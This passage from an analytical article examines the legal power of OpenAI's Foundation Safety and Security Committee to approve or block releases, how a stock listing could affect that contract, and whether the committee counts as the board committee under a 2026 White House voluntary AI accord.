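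Even when a report comes, it might reveal little about the committee. Paragraph 17 doesn't mention safety and makes the company responsible for the report. The company could describe its popular products as progress toward benefiting humanity and mention the committee in one sentence. Not For Private Gain asked for much more information, including how dual directors handle their conflicts and whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyers.

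The coalition was right to ask about lawyers. If the committee and the company disagreed about the approval right, the committee would need legal advice on a contract between the company and the Foundation. Lawyers who also worked for the company would have a conflict of interest.

Nothing in the memorandum prevents the Foundation from publishing its own yearly count of reviews and delays, so the committee would not have to wait for the company to publish one.

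### Would a stock listing preserve the committee's contract?

On the day OpenAI restructured, Altman called a stock market listing "the most likely path" for the company. Exame's *Após semestre difícil, OpenAI vê receita anualizada crescer 70%, diz Brockman* (2026) cited a Reuters report that Brockman expected OpenAI to be ready to list in 2027, though he set no date. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that the committee's contractual rights would survive, and the company does not appear to have answered publicly.

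Selling shares to the public would not normally end the contract, because the company would remain the same legal entity with the same obligations. The contract is more vulnerable while the company prepares to list. Bankers and lawyers often want to simplify a company's agreements with its major shareholders first, and a right to block products could worry investors. Unless the contract lets the company leave on its own, the Foundation would have to agree to any change. Nine of the Foundation's directors would be making that decision while also preparing the company for the sale.

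The memorandum specifically bars the company from ending the services agreement without the Foundation's consent, but paragraph 9 has no such protection for the approval right. The unpublished contract may contain one, and ending the approval right would probably break the promise in paragraph 9 anyway. The omission is still worrying, because the drafters wrote this protection for the services agreement but not for the approval right, where the committee needs it most.

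A listing could also help outsiders, because American securities rules require companies going public to file important contracts and warn investors about major risks. The committee's power to stop a flagship product from launching is a major risk, and the Foundation is one of the largest shareholders. OpenAI would therefore probably have to describe the approval right in its prospectus, and it might have to file the contract itself, perhaps with parts blacked out. Investors could learn more about the committee's power from these filings than the public did from the agreements meant to protect it.

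After a listing, the committee's decisions could move OpenAI's share price. If the shares fell 8 percent on news of a delayed release, everyone at OpenAI, including the committee's members, would know within minutes. The mission-only rule would still require the members to ignore the price, but that would be harder when it affected employees, journalists and the Foundation's own grant budget.

### The White House accord

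On September 29, 2026, OpenAI and five other companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. According to thezvi, OpenAI has presented its November agreements with outside assessors as part of meeting its commitments under the accord. OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly whether the Safety and Security Committee is its board committee under the accord.

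The committee would be a natural choice for the one the accord calls for, since it already exists and can halt releases. But it belongs to the Foundation, while the companies that build the models signed the accord, so OpenAI could decide that the accord calls for a committee of the company's own board. Choosing the existing committee might give it a reason to receive the external auditor's findings directly, but would not make its authority harder to remove, because the accord is voluntary. If OpenAI set up a second committee instead, management could take safety questions first to that committee, whose directors would have no documented power to halt a release.
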